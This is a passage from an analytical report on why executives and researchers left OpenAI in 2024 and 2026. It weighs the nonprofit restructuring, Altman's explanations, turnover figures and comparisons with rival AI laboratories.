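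On 25 September, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) reported that OpenAI planned to turn its core business into a public benefit corporation and remove the cap on investors' returns, with the nonprofit keeping only a minority stake. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not say whether it would still control the business.

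OpenAI argued for the restructuring in a December 2024 post, *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*. It proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business while the nonprofit held shares and pursued charitable work. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned the most disputed part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

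OpenAI completed the restructuring on that basis in October 2025. Critics still doubt how effective the Foundation's control is. The website *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the PBC they are supposed to oversee. The plan that employees heard about in September 2024 was more radical than the one OpenAI carried out, and the later retreat does not change what they feared at the time.

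### Does the timing fit?

Murati, McGrew and Zoph all resigned on the day of the Reuters report, and many people linked their exits to the restructuring. On stage in Turin the next day, Altman called reports of such a link "totally not true", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says Executive Departures Are Unrelated to Restructuring* (2024). He said the three were ready for "new chapters in their lives". He added that the board had been thinking about a restructuring for "almost a year", Coulter, Piovaccari and Pollina reported in *OpenAI CEO denies exec departures linked to restructuring*.

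Altman had an obvious interest in denying a link, since OpenAI was raising billions of dollars that week, but the dates partly support him. The table lists the thirteen prominent departures of 2024 and what the public knew of the plan at the time of each.

| Period in 2024 | What the public knew | Who left |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | Little or nothing definite | Karpathy, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike |
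| June to 24 September | Rumours, then Altman's remarks to staff | Deng (perhaps earlier), Schulman |
| 25 September | The Reuters report | Murati, McGrew, Zoph |
| October to December | The plan in outline | Brundage, Weng, Campbell, Radford |

Nine of the thirteen had therefore resigned by the day Reuters published the details, and four of them had left before the rumours had much substance. Few people had heard of the for-profit plan when Leike left, so it is a poor explanation for his exit, and he had given a different reason.

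Altman's "almost a year" complicates this defence. If it is accurate, the board was already considering a new structure around the time of the crisis, and senior people could have known long before any reporter did. The date of a news story would then be weak evidence of when an executive such as Murati learned of the plan. But earlier knowledge would also make the events of 25 September less suspicious, because someone who had known about the plan for months had no special reason to resign on the day the press reported it.

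Altman told staff that the company had chosen to announce the three resignations together, so they don't count as three separate pieces of evidence. The funding round may also explain why the resignations and the restructuring came at the same time, because investors wanted a simpler structure and OpenAI would have wanted any change of leadership settled. The timing is striking, but it can't establish a cause without a statement or document from the people concerned.

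Reports that Altman would profit personally made the plan look worse. *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI might give him 7% of the company, worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation being discussed. Altman told employees that talk of a "giant equity stake" was "just not true" and that there were "no current plans", according to NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, said the directors had discussed giving Altman equity but not specific figures. Altman was therefore denying the size of the stake and any settled plan, though the board had considered the idea. None of the three executives who resigned that week publicly cited the possible stake as a reason for leaving.

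### Former employees against the conversion

Some former staff disliked the plan. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, wrote on 29 September 2024 that the nonprofit's control and the profit cap were "part of why I joined in 2019", and that removing them felt like "a step in the wrong direction". But she had already resigned in May. Kahn and colleagues also found current employees who did not mind the change and hoped for fewer arguments once their most cautious coworkers had gone.

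The objections became more organised in April 2025. Former employees joined academics and others in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. That month twelve former employees, including Campbell, Kokotajlo and Krueger, also asked the court in Musk's case to accept a brief opposing the conversion. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people.

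Signing such a brief is good evidence of what a person thought in April 2025, but much weaker evidence of why they had resigned. At least four of the signatories (Kokotajlo, Krueger, Todor Markov and Jeffrey Wu) had left by the end of August 2024, before Altman's remarks to staff became public. Campbell left two months after the Reuters report and could have cited the restructuring, but she didn't mention it in her farewell message. She wrote about her team, her work and the colleagues who had left.

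The two explanations are still connected. People who had joined OpenAI partly because a charity controlled it may have seen the for-profit plan as confirmation that commercial priorities had won. For those who had already left, the plan could only strengthen a judgement they had made on other grounds.

The Musk v. Altman trial did not settle whether the turn to products and the for-profit plan drove people out. In May 2026 the jury found against Musk because he had brought his claims too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and did not have to decide why anyone had resigned.

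## How did OpenAI explain the turnover, and do the staff figures support it?

OpenAI's fullest explanation of the 2024 departures is a note that Altman sent to staff on 25 September, the day Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned. "Leadership changes are a natural part of companies," he wrote, especially fast-growing, demanding ones, but he admitted that it was not natural for this change to be so abrupt. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces the note and the three executives' farewell messages.

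Murati had told Altman only that morning. He said her reasons for leaving so suddenly were that there is never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to go while OpenAI was doing well. He wrote that all three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", and that Murati's timing made it sensible to announce the departures together and organise a single handover.

The farewell messages are mostly consistent with Altman's account. McGrew, who had joined in January 2017, wrote that it was time for a break and promised to stay for two months to help his successors. Zoph called his resignation a personal decision about the next phase of his career. Murati thanked Altman and Brockman for their trust. But people rarely attack their employer in a farewell message, and Zoph later joined Murati's new company. She may have recruited him only after they had both resigned,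 so his move does not disprove Altman's claim that the three decided "independently", but Altman could only repeat what they had told him.

Altman also described the change as an early succession, writing that he had long planned for Mark Chen to take over from McGrew "someday". Six people would now report to Altman directly: Chen, Pachocki, Achiam, the security chief Matt Knight, and Kevin Weil and Srinivas Narayanan, who led the Applied team. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, reported that six people were taking new roles. This overstates the change, because by Altman's account Weil and Narayanan were continuing as before and Knight had already been in his job for a long time. In Turin the next day, where he denied any link to the restructuring, Altman said he would "flatten" the company's structure and promote a "new generation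 of leaders", according to Bloomberg.

Later events partly support the idea of a planned succession. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* reports that Mark Chen became chief research officer, McGrew's old title, in March 2025. But Weil, Narayanan and Achiam had left by August 2026, so OpenAI lost half of Altman's six direct reports within two years.

The company said far less about the earlier exits. It did not immediately comment when news of Schulman's and Deng's departures broke in August (Fortune, 2024). When Quiroz-Gutierrez asked about Murati in September, a spokesperson pointed to Altman's post. The claim that the turnover was natural therefore came largely from Altman, whose note gave no figures to support it.

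### How many staff left after the crisis?

Sherwood News soon tested the claim in *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*. Nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the employee letter, so reporters used it as a staff list for November 2023. They took the 702 names on the latest published version they could find and asked Live Data Technologies, a workforce data company, to check them against LinkedIn and other public job records. By September 2024, 41 of the 702 had left, or about 6% in ten months.

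Sherwood News counted only people who were at OpenAI during the board crisis, so new hires could not dilute the result. OpenAI was hiring so fast that an ordinary turnover rate, which divides leavers by current staff, would have looked low even if many veterans had left.

The true loss was probably higher than 6%. People often update their profiles months after changing jobs, and some have no public profile. The list was also incomplete, since 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees eventually signed the letter. Even if all 68 employees who were not on the list had left, OpenAI would have lost 109 of 770 people, or 14%, assuming Live Data missed no departures among the people on it.

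Signatories had also publicly backed Altman, so they were less likely than other employees to resign over his return. This hardly affects the company-wide figure, because so few people refused to sign, but it matters much more for the departures that made the news. Sherwood News noted that many of the researchers and executives on its own list of notable exits had not signed, although Schulman had. The analysis also stopped too early to cover Brundage, Weng, Campbell and Radford, and McGrew was still helping with the handover.

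### Low turnover and heavy losses at the top

In the same period, OpenAI lost three of the six co-founders who had been there when the crisis began and, by Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of its roughly 30 long-term safety researchers. These losses are compatible with 6% turnover across the company because both groups were small. The three co-founders made up 0.4% of the staff, and losing 14 safety researchers would have added less than two percentage points to turnover.

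The 6% figure is good evidence that staff did not leave in large numbers after Altman returned, but it is poor evidence about his executives and safety researchers, who had different reasons to leave and better opportunities elsewhere. Executives dealt with Altman directly, and the Superalignment team had lacked computing power. An engineer working on ChatGPT may have had no such grievance, and probably had a financial stake in a company that investors were about to value at $150 billion.

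Estimates of OpenAI's headcount by then conflict. Sherwood News gave 1,700, while Meyer and Goldman put it at 3,500 or more, based on people who named OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn. Such a count may include contractors or outdated profiles, but neither article explains its figure well enough to resolve the difference. On either estimate, Altman was right that OpenAI was growing unusually fast, and newcomers outnumbered the people who had lived through the crisis. The 661 signatories who remained would have made up 39% of a staff of 1,700 and 19% of a staff of 3,500.

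### How OpenAI compares with other AI companies

Whether OpenAI's turnover was "natural" also depends on how many staff other companies lose. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many new employees were still at each company two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left.

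| Company | Still there after two years, from SignalFire | Hires per departure, from Nolan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

OpenAI kept its recruits about as well as Meta, an ordinary large technology company, but clearly worse than Anthropic and DeepMind, its closest rivals for researchers. Altman's description is therefore fair by the standards of the wider industry, but harder to defend by those of the leading AI laboratories.

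The 67% looks much worse than Sherwood's result because it means losing roughly 18% of new employees a year. But the two analyses covered different people and periods. SignalFire followed recent hires, who may leave more readily, while Sherwood News included veterans. SignalFire's figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Someone who joined in January 2021 reached the two-year mark ten months before the board fired Altman, so the 67% cannot isolate the effect of the crisis. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were still too small and young for anyone to assess their retention easily.

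Zeki's ratios are even less suitable for judging why people left. A company that doubles its staff will hire many people for each one it loses, even if those who leave are unhappy. Zeki also excluded managers and executives, whose departures attracted the most attention in 2024.

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Part of that gap may reflect OpenAI's larger size and Anthropic's novelty, and SignalFire considered some movement towards a "hot new startup" normal. The ratio was even higher between DeepMind and Anthropic, at nearly 11 to 1, although DeepMind had been through neither a board crisis nor a fight over nonprofit control.

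### Exhaustion, rivalry and money

Some people may have left OpenAI in 2024 for reasons unrelated to the board or the restructuring. Altman suggested one such reason, exhaustion, when he called leading a team there "relentless" and "all-consuming". In Turin he described living through the company's growth as "crazy and intense and exhausting". McGrew's wish for a break after nearly eight years and Brockman's sabbatical fit this explanation well. It is a weaker explanation for people who moved straight to another demanding job, such as Schulman, who went to Anthropic, and Sutskever, who founded a company within weeks.

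Evidence of disputes over territory is thinner. It includes Zoph's fight with Zaremba over computing power and Sutskever's complaint about what Altman had told him and Pachocki. Сизов (2026), in *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, retells a TechCrunch article that cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. According to Hao, Brockman stirred up internal rivalry that helped bring on the board crisis. These accounts make OpenAI sound like a hard place to be an executive, but none of them connects a dispute to a particular resignation in 2024. Murati, McGrew and Zoph also did not mention pay in their farewell messages.

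Money was available to those who left. By the time Murati resigned, investors had already put $1 billion into Sutskever's start-up, which Hetzner calculated as about $100 million per employee. Her own company raised about $2 billion in its first funding round the following July, according to Fortune. Fortune (2025) also described rival companies trying to keep their best researchers with very high pay and strict noncompetes, contracts that stop people from leaving for a competitor.

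Six of the thirteen prominent people who left OpenAI in 2024 founded or joined a rival AI developer: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Murati, Zoph and Weng. Competition for researchers is a plausible part of the reason they left. It is not a good explanation for Kokotajlo, Brundage and Campbell, who left for independent or nonprofit research, where high pay is unlikely. Even if Anthropic also paid Leike well, that would not make his complaints about safety less serious.

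Rivals can offer more than pay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that leading researchers also want computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Start-ups that offer all this also lose people. Weng announced in July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab because being a co-founder was affecting her health. She was the fourth co-founder to leave in a year, and days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Zoph had returned that January. Their willingness to return makes it less likely that either had permanently lost faith in Altman.

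DeepMind provides the closest comparison. In the summer of 2026 it lost several of its best-known researchers, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic, and Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, who founded a start-up. Current and former staff told Nolan about aggressive offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. They also had a complaint similar to Leike's and Campbell's. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," one former engineer said, until Google asked them to build products. DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company, so a turn to products can evidently drive researchers away without a dispute over a charity's control.

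### OpenAI's executives left again in 2026

OpenAI's leadership kept changing after 2024, which counts against the view that that year's departures were a one-time aftermath of the crisis. In April 2026 two top executives went on leave for health reasons and Brad Lightcap gave up his post as chief operating officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Later that month Weil, Narayanan and Bill Peebles, who had run the video app Sora, announced their exits on the same day. Quartz (2026) linked the timing to OpenAI's decision to shut down side projects before a possible share listing.

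More executives left over the summer. Forlini (2026) reports in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that Zoph left for a second time in June, five months after returning. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down in July because of her health. In August Lightcap said he was leaving to "start something new", and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after less than a year. By the end of the month more than a dozen executives had left, including the head of data centres, Chris Malone, who had dropped several levels in a reorganisation, according to Сизов.

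OpenAI's explanation had hardly changed since Altman called leadership changes natural two years earlier. Outlook Business reports that Brockman told CNBC the exits were not very unusual. But a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) said people saw the departures as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership", and TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a "pressure cooker" culture. Money may also have made leaving easier, since two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million by selling shares back to the company.

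Several of these people had no connection with the events of 2023. Dresser spent nine months at OpenAI and her colleague Kaylin Voss only five, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. The company had also completed its restructuring the previous October. OpenAI can evidently lose a large group of leaders within months without a board crisis or a pending restructuring to explain it. It also lost a group of leaders before the crisis, when they left to found Anthropic in 2021. The many resignations in the year after Altman's return are therefore weaker evidence that the crisis drove people out than they seemed in 2024.

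In 2024 OpenAI lost mainly researchers and safety staff, whereas most of the best-known people who left in 2026 ran products, sales or operations, and OpenAI may have wanted some of them to go. But safety leaders left in 2026 as well. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Achiam, whom Altman had chosen in his 2024 note to keep the company true to its mission. Their reasons are mostly unknown, and Heidecke reportedly left as part of a reorganisation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Still, a second run of safety departures is easier to explain by a lasting conflict over priorities than by the five-day board crisis of November 2023.
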